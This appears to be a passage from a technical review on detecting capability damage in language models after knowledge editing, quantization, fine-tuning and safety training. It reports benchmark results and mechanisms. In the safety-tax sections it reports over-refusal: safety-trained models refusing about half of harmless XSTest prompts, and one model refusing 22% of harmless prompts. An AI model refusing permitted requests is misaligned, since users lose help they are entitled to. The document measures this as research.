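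Accuracy fell suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over about one tenth of the capacity, or roughly ten items for a model that can count to 100. A boundary this sharp should make small shifts easy to see, but two single scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. Dai and Fan got steadier results when they repeated only the lengths around the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of capacity in nine models.

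Capacity also depends on the items being counted and the separators between them. One leading model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). In a comparison of 16 models and 11 combinations of item and separator, the model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the combination for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the combination for 30%. An original model and its altered copy are probably even more alike, so a change of separator between tests could easily look like damage.

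Written reasoning didn't usually help models count. In 77 models that can reason or answer directly, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that notes help little when all the items look the same, because the model can't tell which item a note refers to. Written reasoning did help models track swapped objects, which have names. It raised the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6. A canary that tests tracking would therefore have to keep the reasoning setting fixed.

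Across 24 models, those with higher counting capacity tended to be able to complete longer tasks, as estimated by the evaluation organization METR. The correlation held after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). Because this result compares different models, it doesn't show that a model will get worse at long tasks when an intervention lowers its counting capacity.

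### Why models miscount

Tokenization is one cause, at least for letters. A model that receives "str" as a single token doesn't see the letter "r" separately. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, had GPT-4o mini count the "a"s in strings of 30 to 40 letters. When it counted step by step, it was right 2.0% of the time if the letters ran together and 56.1% if punctuation made each letter a separate token. When it had to answer immediately, the figures were 6.4% and 7.9%, so separate tokens helped much only when the model could write out its count.

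Tokenization doesn't explain errors in counting lists of whole words. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. All seven scored 7 to 24 points higher on random strings than on common words, although the strings used about four times as many tokens per item.

The models made different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. OLMo-2-32B often gave one of a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers were almost always too low. When a model was wrong, a probe could still read the true count from its last layer 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. Having the model list the items before giving the total nearly eliminated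 the errors in all three models tested this way.

Dai and Fan found a partly similar pattern in six open models. Beyond each model's counting capacity, the signal in an early layer still rose with the true count, though more weakly. The signal in the last layer fell as the count rose. No layer still held the exact number, so long strings seem to degrade the model's internal count as well as its answer.

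The same symptom can also have different causes. Qwen and Gemma-2-27B both tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In the larger Qwen model, this change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

A lower score on a counting canary may therefore reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a lost ability to count. Asking the model to list the items first is an easy recovery test. If the errors then disappear, the model can still count.

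### Tests before and after an intervention

Fine-tuning has mostly left binding intact or improved it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that, on 500 prompts, versions of Llama-7B trained on arithmetic were better than the original at finding objects in boxes. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), extra training on code helped consistently, while extra training on mathematics made little difference. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured OLMo-2-7B's capacity before and after three stages of post-training and got 16 pairs every time, though their coarse test could have missed a modest change.

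Counting was less stable. Instruction tuning widened the accuracy gap between even and odd list lengths from 47 to 77 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 22 to 53 points in Qwen2.5-14B. A counting canary could therefore raise false alarms after ordinary fine-tuning. None of these experiments compared binding or counting with wider damage to the same models, so they can't show whether either skill fails early.

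The closest quantization tests use two tasks from RULER: following a value through a chain of variables (variable tracking) and finding the most common words. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) describes a version of the word task in which ten words appear 30 times each among others that appear three times each. Three papers report results on such tasks with the cache of keys and values stored in fewer bits.

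*Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* reports the largest loss in variable tracking. With the crude four-bit cache, Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 23% on texts of 4,000 tokens and to 20% on texts of 8,000. It lost a smaller share of its score on questions about a passage. A better method using 4.89 bits kept variable tracking at 100%.

*KVLinC* (2025) gives scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a cache of about 2.5 bits, made with an existing method called KIVI. They correspond to these shares of the original scores:

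| Task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest single needle | 99% | 99% |
| Questions about a passage | 96% | 88% |
| Common words | 83% | 58% |
| Variable tracking | 77% | 86% |
| Hardest-hit single needle | 53% | 55% |
| Hardest-hit multi-key needle | 21% | 6% |

Scores on variable tracking and word counting fell more than scores on ordinary questions, but scores on the worst-affected needle tests fell even more. The multi-key test also requires binding, but that can't fully explain its collapse, because one single-needle test lost nearly half its score without any decoys.

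*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* found a different order. With a partly quantized cache and texts of 32,000 tokens, all four needle tests stayed at 100%, the common-word score fell, and the variable-tracking score rose by 8.8 points. Each task had only about 20 trials, so the rise may be due to chance.

All three papers changed the stored record of the text, which these tasks depend on directly, but not the weights. Direct tests of binding or counting after weight quantization, pruning or knowledge editing seem to be rare, so the case for using these skills as canaries rests on reasoning about how they work rather than on measurements of their sensitivity.

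### The missing experiment

A researcher could fill this gap by measuring the binding and counting capacities of several intact models, then damaging copies of each in small steps. The steps might run from eight bits per weight down to three, from one removed layer to eight, or from ten knowledge edits to a thousand. At each step, the researcher would measure both capacities again, along with general benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. The prompts, separators and reasoning setting would stay the same throughout, and the intact model's single-pair score would be the baseline for binding.

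Repeated scans of the intact model would show how much each score varies by chance. A capacity would count as an early warning if it fell by more than this chance variation at a milder step than the first one that lowered the general benchmarks. Some of the copies should also have undergone harmless changes, such as eight-bit quantization or a light fine-tune that left every other score intact, because any alarm on them would be false.

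## Multi-hop reasoning after knowledge edits

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by combining two or more facts. After a knowledge edit, researchers use multi-hop questions in two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. In a carry-through test, they check whether the new fact changes the answers that depend on it. In an untouched-fact test, they check whether the model can still combine facts that nobody edited. Only the untouched-fact test could serve as a canary, because the carry-through test doesn't detect collateral damage.

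### Both tests on one edit

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has become prime minister of the United Kingdom. The table adds two facts about Japan, which the edit should not affect.

| Question after the edit | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
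|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | The edit failed |
| Who is the wife of the UK's prime minister? | Akshata Murty | The edit did not carry through |
| Which country is Mount Fuji in? | Japan | The model lost an unrelated fact |
| What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo | The model lost an unrelated fact |
| What is the capital of the country that Mount Fuji is in? | Tokyo | If it still knows both facts, the model has trouble combining them |

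The single-fact questions about Japan are necessary because a model that has forgotten where Mount Fuji is will fail the last question even if its reasoning is intact. The original model must also get all three Japan questions right, since otherwise a wrong answer after the edit would not show that the model had lost an ability.

Hsueh and colleagues' survey of editing also separates carry-through, which editing researchers call portability, from damage to unrelated facts and general ability. The survey lists MQuAKE, a widely used set of multi-hop questions about edited facts, under portability. A low MQuAKE score is therefore not in itself a sign that an edit has harmed the model.

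### Why a healthy model can fail to carry an edit through

Gao and colleagues edited Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tested it on two datasets based on MQuAKE. One of them, FictBio, contains realistic changes, such as a new government minister or company head, but uses invented people whom the model can't already know. One editing method was AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts each weight change to directions with little effect on a sample of existing knowledge. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave 96.5% of the new facts correctly when asked directly and 63.2% when the question was reworded, but it answered only 4.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

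Forgotten facts can't explain a score that low. The edited model still correctly answered 85.9% of questions about neighbouring facts, down from 97.0% before the edits. If it could reliably combine the facts it could recall individually, it should have correctly answered about 54% of questions that join one edited fact to one other (0.632 × 0.859).

Carry-through can fail even if the weights haven't changed. GRACE, another editing method, stores new facts in a separate memory. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GRACE on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model. After a series of edits, the model recalled 38% of the new facts but answered only 4.0% of the questions about their consequences, slightly less than the 4.4% before any edits. Its score on unrelated questions did not change. A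 developer who used carry-through as a canary would have wrongly concluded that the edits had damaged the model.

A method that damages more neighbouring facts can also lead to better multi-hop answers. Gao and colleagues used a second dataset, MQuAKE-CF, whose edits are deliberately false. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new answers, Qwen3-32B got only 52.7% of neighbouring facts right, compared with 76.1% after AlphaEdit. But the fine-tuned model answered 23.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, while the AlphaEdit model answered 17.6%.

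Reasoning can make a model reject an edit. When the AlphaEdit model reasoned in writing before it answered, its direct recall of the FictBio edits fell from 96.5% to 17.5%, while its score on neighbouring facts rose to 92.1%. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American millionaire, was married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled this, called it fictional in its written reasoning and reverted to its earlier knowledge. It failed the carry-through question because it detected a conflict that a less careful model might have missed.

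Different training can largely solve the problem. Gao and colleagues wrote a short background story around each new fact and had the model make up multi-hop questions that required the fact. A copy of the model that could see the story answered these questions, and the edited model learned to give the same answers without seeing it. On MQuAKE-CF, this raised the multi-hop score to 83.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning, compared with 60.8% for the same kind of training on direct questions. The researchers had kept only test questions that the original model could answer using the old facts, so it already had the necessary reasoning ability, but most editing methods did not connect the new fact to it.

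### The single-edit collapses of 2024

In 2024, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reported that a single ROME edit can wreck a model. The experiments applied each edit in CounterFact, a standard dataset of false facts, to a fresh copy of the model. The great majority did no such harm, but 77 edits wrecked GPT-2-XL, 85 wrecked GPT-J and 21 wrecked Llama2-7B. In the two older models, the subject of a harmful edit was usually a single common word at the start of the sentence, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama2-7B, it was usually a name that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr."

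In the worst Llama2-7B case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy on PIQA, a commonsense test with two options per question, fell from 78% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

Running a set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so the paper proposed using perplexity as a warning sign of damage. Its large-scale screening measured perplexity on only 50 sentences and treated a value above 1,000 as collapse. To test this approach, the researchers produced edited copies of three models, with 23 levels of perplexity for each model. Scores on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose.

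Locality was much worse at detecting damage. One edit changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. It raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but got a perfect locality score. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and left both perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged, but its locality score was zero.

However, a model can be partly damaged while its perplexity is still below the alarm threshold. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B's perplexity was about 100, a tenth of the threshold. Corrected for chance, the model retained 73% of its performance on PIQA and 70% on HellaSwag, both commonsense tests. But its score on Natural Questions, which requires written answers to factual questions, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. In this case, testing factual recall would have revealed the damage much earlier than perplexity or the commonsense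 tests.

### More edits, and which ability goes first

In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues tested models over long sequences of edits and found roughly equal harm to all abilities. Most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits. After 100 edits with ROME, Llama2-7B scored close to zero on every benchmark in the comparison. After 10,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, models answered any prompt with empty text or random characters.

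One GSM8K problem illustrates the stage before total collapse. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B still calculated 180 and 126 correctly, but it left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it answered 126. The model could still do the individual calculations but no longer used them to answer the question asked. A canary that tested arithmetic alone might have missed this failure, though this is only one example.

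The table shows cases where the models were damaged but not yet destroyed. It converts Li and colleagues' accuracies to retention to make it easier to see whether one ability fell first. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%.

| Model and edits | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, 100 MEMIT edits | 92% | 68% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 50 ROME edits | 57% | 73% | 57% |
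| Mistral-7B, 50 ROME edits | 37% | 42% | 44% |
| Llama2-7B, 50 ROME edits | 10% | 29% | 1% |

Mathematics fell first only in the MEMIT case. In the three ROME cases, GSM8K held up at least as well as MMLU. The Llama2-7B figures are less reliable because the unedited model solved only 14.4% of the GSM8K problems and was not far above chance on MMLU. Mistral-7B gives the fairest comparison, and its three abilities fell by similar amounts. After 20 ROME edits, it still retained at least 96% of its original score on every test, so its GSM8K score gave no early sign of the later drop.

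The damage doesn't depend only on the number of edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reports that 107 ROME edits left Llama2-7B almost intact, whereas Li and colleagues found that 100 destroyed it. The first sequence excluded edits already known to wreck a model. A few such edits in the second sequence, or different software settings, could explain the difference.

### A reasoning model after 10 and 100 edits

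Ren and colleagues updated this comparison by testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harder problems. Besides ROME and AlphaEdit, they used RECT, which discards the smaller entries of each weight change, and MEND, which trains a helper network to produce the changes. The mathematics average covers five tests, including the competition tests AIME 2024 and MATH-500. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and ARC is the harder part of the science exam.

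| Method and edits | Mathematics average | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 53.5% | 36.4% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 87.8% |
| ROME, 10 | 50.7% | 31.0% | 82.2% | 43.3% | 85.2% |
| ROME, 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RECT, 10 | 45.1% | 33.0% | 83.6% | 44.7% | 86.3% |
| RECT, 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, 10 | 53.9% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 45.5% | 88.0% |
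| AlphaEdit, 100 | 53.1% | 35.3% | 81.4% | 45.8% | 88.1% |
| MEND, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RECT's reported mathematics average after 10 edits is probably too low. Its score on AMC, another competition test, is identical to its AIME 2024 score, which looks like a copying mistake. Without AMC, the average falls by only 1.6 points, from 49.7% to 48.1%.

Reasoning didn't clearly fall before other abilities. After 10 ROME edits, the model retained 95% of its mathematics average, 92% of its above-chance score on MMLU-Pro and 96% on ARC. It retained only 85% of its AIME 2024 score, but that test has just 30 problems, and the model retained 97% on AIME 2025. The largest apparent loss was on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult four-option science test, where the score fell from 28.8% to 18.7%, but the original score was too close to chance for a fair comparison.

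After 100 ROME edits, the benchmark scores could no longer be usefully compared. The model scored zero on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%, so it was no longer giving usable answers. The experiment didn't test the benchmarks between 10 and 100 edits, so it can't show whether some failed before others. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalled 73% of the new facts after 10 ROME edits, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. A developer would therefore need to test every few edits to catch a gradual decline.

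AlphaEdit gives the clearest contrast between carry-through and collateral damage. After 100 edits, the reasoning model kept 99% of its mathematics average, but after sequential editing with the same method, it correctly answered only 7.6% of the questions about the edits' consequences. Mathematics problems are only a rough substitute for a test of untouched facts, because they provide most of the information the model needs, whereas the Mount Fuji question requires it to recall both facts.

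### How edits build up in the weights

Successive ROME or MEMIT edits add their low-rank changes to the same few matrices. After T edits, an edited matrix is

W_T = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where W₀ is the original matrix and each Δ is one edit's change. How fast the total grows depends on how much the changes overlap. A hundred changes of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point in the same direction, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

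Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, investigated which parts of the original matrix this total disturbs. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and outputs it in the direction u. The dominant directions are those with the largest strengths. In LLaMA3-8B, the researchers kept only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the sum of all strengths. This preserved about 63% of the model's performance on GLUE, a set of language classification tasks. They then added the same amount of random noise to different groups of directions. Noise in the dominant directions sharply lowered the GLUE scores, while noise in the weakest directions had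 little effect.

They also made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. GLUE performance was stable in the early rounds, fell quickly after the tenth and had almost disappeared by the twentieth. Over the same period, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones. On this account, a model loses many abilities together because they all depend on the same few directions. But a measure of overall change in the dominant part dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so it would have revealed the damage late.

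Protecting the dominant directions tests the explanation better than observing their rotation does. The researchers' method, REVIVE, splits each edit into components that each map an input direction to an output direction, then removes every component in which either direction is dominant. With REVIVE, MEMIT had an 83% edit success rate on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 ZsRE edits, whereas ordinary MEMIT degraded rapidly. GLUE performance also declined much less. These results support the explanation, but removing components also makes each edit smaller, which may account for part of the benefit.

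Ren and colleagues instead locate the weakness in directions along which the layer's outputs normally vary very little. They divide an edit's effect along each direction by the outputs' usual variation in that direction. A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation where outputs normally vary by 10, but ten times the usual variation where they normally vary by 0.01.

This ratio separates harmful edits from harmless ones poorly. In the edited layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit change exceeded the usual variation in nearly all of the 4,096 directions, yet most single edits do no visible harm. A MEND edit exceeded it in at most 14 directions per layer, but MEND destroyed the model's recall of new facts within 10 edits. As ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated, higher ratios accompanied worse editing results, but the growing number of edits could explain both. The dominant-direction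 account has better support because noise in those directions caused damage and protecting them reduced it.

### Editors that last for thousands of edits

Editing methods also differ in how quickly their changes accumulate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, calculated upper limits on how large the weights can grow. The original MEMIT computes each edit as if there had been no earlier ones, so the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. AlphaEdit and similar methods also try to preserve the earlier edits. This makes the limit on each new change shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the limit on the total grows like

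1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≈ ln t

If the first edit can add at most one unit, 10,000 edits can add as many as 10,000 units with the original MEMIT approach, but only about 10 if each edit accounts for the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' own method updates the weights after each edit to match what MEMIT would have produced if all the edits so far had arrived together, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of edits.

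These limits assume that the keys and the corrections stay about the same size. Near collapse, distorted weights can produce larger keys and corrections, so each edit can make the next one more damaging. This could explain why a model may seem undamaged for thousands of edits and then fail suddenly. With a version of MEMIT that preserved earlier edits, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply.

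Liu and colleagues then made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time, using the version of MEMIT that matches a single large batch. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the scores changed as follows:

| Test | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Sentiment classification | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Judging grammar | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 83.5% | 80.5% |
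| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |

Knowledge and simple classification stayed stable. Scores on the four general tests move in half-point steps, as they would with 200 questions each, so the small differences between them could be due to chance. Locality was already very low after 1,000 edits, which suggests that the edits had affected similar facts even though general ability was stable.

The tests of REVIVE and the batch-matching method mainly require only a label or an option letter, so they provide little evidence about whether mathematics or multi-hop reasoning would survive as well. Li and colleagues tested mathematics after 1,000 edits with PMET, a relative of MEMIT. Llama2-7B retained 92% of its GSM8K score and 99% of its above-chance performance on MMLU, so mathematics declined slightly more than MMLU performance. But the same method reduced Mistral-7B to zero on every benchmark after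 20 edits.

Results for MEND vary just as much. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B kept its full scores after 1,000 MEND edits, while in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 107 ordinary MEND edits reduced the same model to guessing. Such differences may come from the implementation, but a model can also keep its abilities because the edits barely changed anything. For example, MEMIT didn't wreck GPT-2-XL in a sequence of 107 difficult edits, but only 23 of them worked. Stable benchmark scores are therefore reassuring only if the edits also succeeded, and Anand's experiments showed that a model can be damaged even when its edits succeed.

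## Lost skills and changed habits after fine-tuning and safety training

Fine-tuning can change both what a model can do and how it answers. A model that fails a math test after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may have picked up a habit, such as writing shorter solutions or refusing more requests, that keeps it from using an ability it still has. The score can be the same in both cases, but a habit may appear only with certain prompts, and a little retraining may reverse it.

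### What instruction tuning and preference tuning change

CapTrack, the test suite by Thede and colleagues, is meant to separate a model's abilities from its habits. Its three groups of tests measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows rules such as a required format. The researchers used it on seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training them on legal or medical data mixed with general data.

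They compared two kinds of training. Instruction tuning taught the models to imitate 60,000 example answers. Preference tuning used 126,000 pairs of answers and made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Preference tuning also measured each change against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large departures.

Instruction tuning did more damage. The table shows how each model family's average scores changed after instruction tuning on the legal data. The percentages are relative to the original score and not corrected for chance.

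| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the expected points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes were in habits, and not all of them are harmful. A law firm, for example, may prefer shorter answers without emojis. In another test, when the researchers cut the question off the end of a long text, Gemma models tried to respond 54.9% less often than before and refused instead. This could be a fault or sensible caution.

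Scores for knowledge and basic skills also fell, by 11.3% in Gemma and 4.3% in Llama, mainly because of lower scores in mathematics and code. Multilingual ability, which CapTrack measures with school math problems in ten languages and questions about texts in six, declined the most. Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4% after instruction tuning, and preference tuning alone caused losses of about 9%.

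The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.4% of its multilingual score after legal training, yet its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, changed by less than 1% with every combination of training methods. A canary based on English mathematics or long texts would probably not have detected such a loss, because Qwen models' mathematics scores stayed stable. Most models' scores on long texts also stayed stable, including on RULER tests with 32,000 tokens.

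When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same amount of general data, some losses shrank and others grew, so specialised data was not the main cause.

Preference tuning after instruction tuning reversed some of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of expected points rose to 4.8% above the original level. This fits the idea that instruction tuning had mostly changed the models' habits. But preference tuning used 126,000 pairs of answers, which is enough to teach a model new behaviour, so the reversal doesn't prove that the old skills were intact.

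### Training on another model's answers

Developers often fine-tune one model on answers written by another because this is a cheap way to get thousands of examples. In 2026, researchers tested how such training affects skills that the examples don't cover. In each pair of models, a "teacher" answered general chat prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and the researchers used LoRA to train a "student" on the answers. They then tested the student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

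The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. The size of the loss varied greatly from pair to pair, and within MATH-500 it was larger on harder problems. Removing the few math problems from the chat prompts made no difference.

Qwen models also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so imitating a weaker model probably doesn't explain the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than its chat answers, even though the numbers were harder for the student to predict. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar text does the damage by forcing large, disruptive changes to the weights.

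The researchers concluded that the training had pushed the students into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas. After training on answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they stopped doing so. Several tests support this explanation:

- **Retraining on the student's own answers.** The researchers took chat answers that the student had written before the experiment and trained it on a small number of them. This usually restored most of its performance quickly. The answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks, so they can hardly have taught the student mathematics.
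- **Supplying an opening.** The researchers gave the altered Qwen model the beginning of a solution by the original Qwen and let it continue. An opening can help any model by giving away part of the solution, so they gave the same openings to Llama models for comparison. The altered Qwen improved much faster.
- **Separating two modes.** The researchers trained students on a mixture of their own answers and the teacher's, with a label in the prompt to tell the two apart. The students then did worse on mathematics only under the teacher's label. If the training had broadly damaged their ability to reason, they should have done worse under both.
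- **Leaving the reasoning untouched.** Some Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before the answer or skip it. The researchers trained two of them with reasoning switched off and tested them with it switched on. These models lost less.

A canary test run in only one of the two modes can miss damage. A developer who ran the math test only under the student's own label would have found no damage, while users whose prompts carried the other label would have had a much weaker model.

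A change of style doesn't explain the whole decline. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse under both labels and recovered only partly. They also gave an altered Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The gap to the original narrowed as the number of attempts grew, so the altered model could still find many of the solutions it had stopped producing reliably, but the gap never closed completely.

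### The safety tax

Reasoning models can lose accuracy when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss and measured it in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned all the weights on one of two datasets, going through 1,000 examples five times.

The datasets teach safety in very different ways. In DirectRefusal, the model always has the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length about the request before it responds. These are the results for s1.1-32B, where the last row is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

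| | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but reduced its reasoning performance far more than SafeChain did. With scores corrected for chance, the model retained 31% of its performance on GPQA, 53% on MATH-500 and 33% on AIME after DirectRefusal, and 79%, 95% and 75% after SafeChain. Performance on multiple-choice science questions therefore fell at least as much as performance on written mathematics, and MATH-500 would have been the weakest warning of the three.

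The other two models were tested only on GPQA. Each lost about 15 points after DirectRefusal. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point after SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did little harm because its examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the model's own writing. But the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points after SafeChain and became no safer.

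Some of the safety tax may consist of changed habits. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, and its MATH-500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. The model also refused about half of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, relying heavily on stock refusal phrases. If it did the same on math problems, it may have failed some of them without trying to solve them.

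Another safety dataset, R1-ACT, lowered the same model's score on MMLU-Pro from 28.7% to 4.3%. Guessing would score about 10%, so many of the outputs probably contained no usable answer, and the score is a poor measure of the knowledge the model retained.

### Safety training that costs less

If unfamiliar writing causes much of the tax, putting the safety examples into the model's own words should reduce it. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rephrase the reasoning and final answer of each example before training the model on them. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on the four reasoning tests in the table (GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro) and 38.3% on the three safety tests.

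| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal, but little of it for STAR-1. It also made the trained model's math solutions more similar to the original model's, as the explanation predicts. However, rewriting may have made DirectRefusal's one-line thought longer and more varied, so a familiar style may not be the only reason for the improvement.

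The tax disappeared in one run, in which Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on rewritten examples with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the original weights in four bits. Safety rose to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose to 59.2%, slightly above its starting point. The comparison run with the original examples can't show whether rewriting made the difference, because its scores on the three safety tests were identical to the model's scores before this training. Either the training on the original examples had almost no effect or the scores contain a copying mistake.

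Reinforcement learning can also keep the cost low. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded models for recognising harmful requests and refusing them helpfully, and trained them on mathematics, code and other tasks at the same time. At each training step, they computed one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. A gradient is a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight. If the product g_s · g_r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. In that case they removed the conflicting part:

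new g_s = g_s − ((g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The safety gradient would push the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning. The corrected gradient is (0, 2), which leaves the first weight unchanged and keeps the rest of the safety update. This protection holds exactly only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training mixture.

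The average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and MMLU fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, while its safety average rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell more, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters gained slightly on the general tests. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient contributed only modestly. Without this step, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%.

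The same experiments suggest that the tax depends heavily on the model and the training settings. When Sun and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, its general average fell by about four points. Xie and colleagues found a loss of 17 points with the same dataset, though they used a different model of similar size and different tests. A model's habits can also change while its reasoning scores stay stable. After the full reinforcement learning method, the model refused 22% of harmless prompts, up from 5%, even though the method includes training against needless refusals.

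### How much a smaller learning rate prevents

At each training step, fine-tuning changes the weights by the gradient times a number called the learning rate. A high rate teaches the new task quickly but moves the model further from its original state. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier experiments came from choosing the rate that gave the best score on the new task, without checking its other effects.

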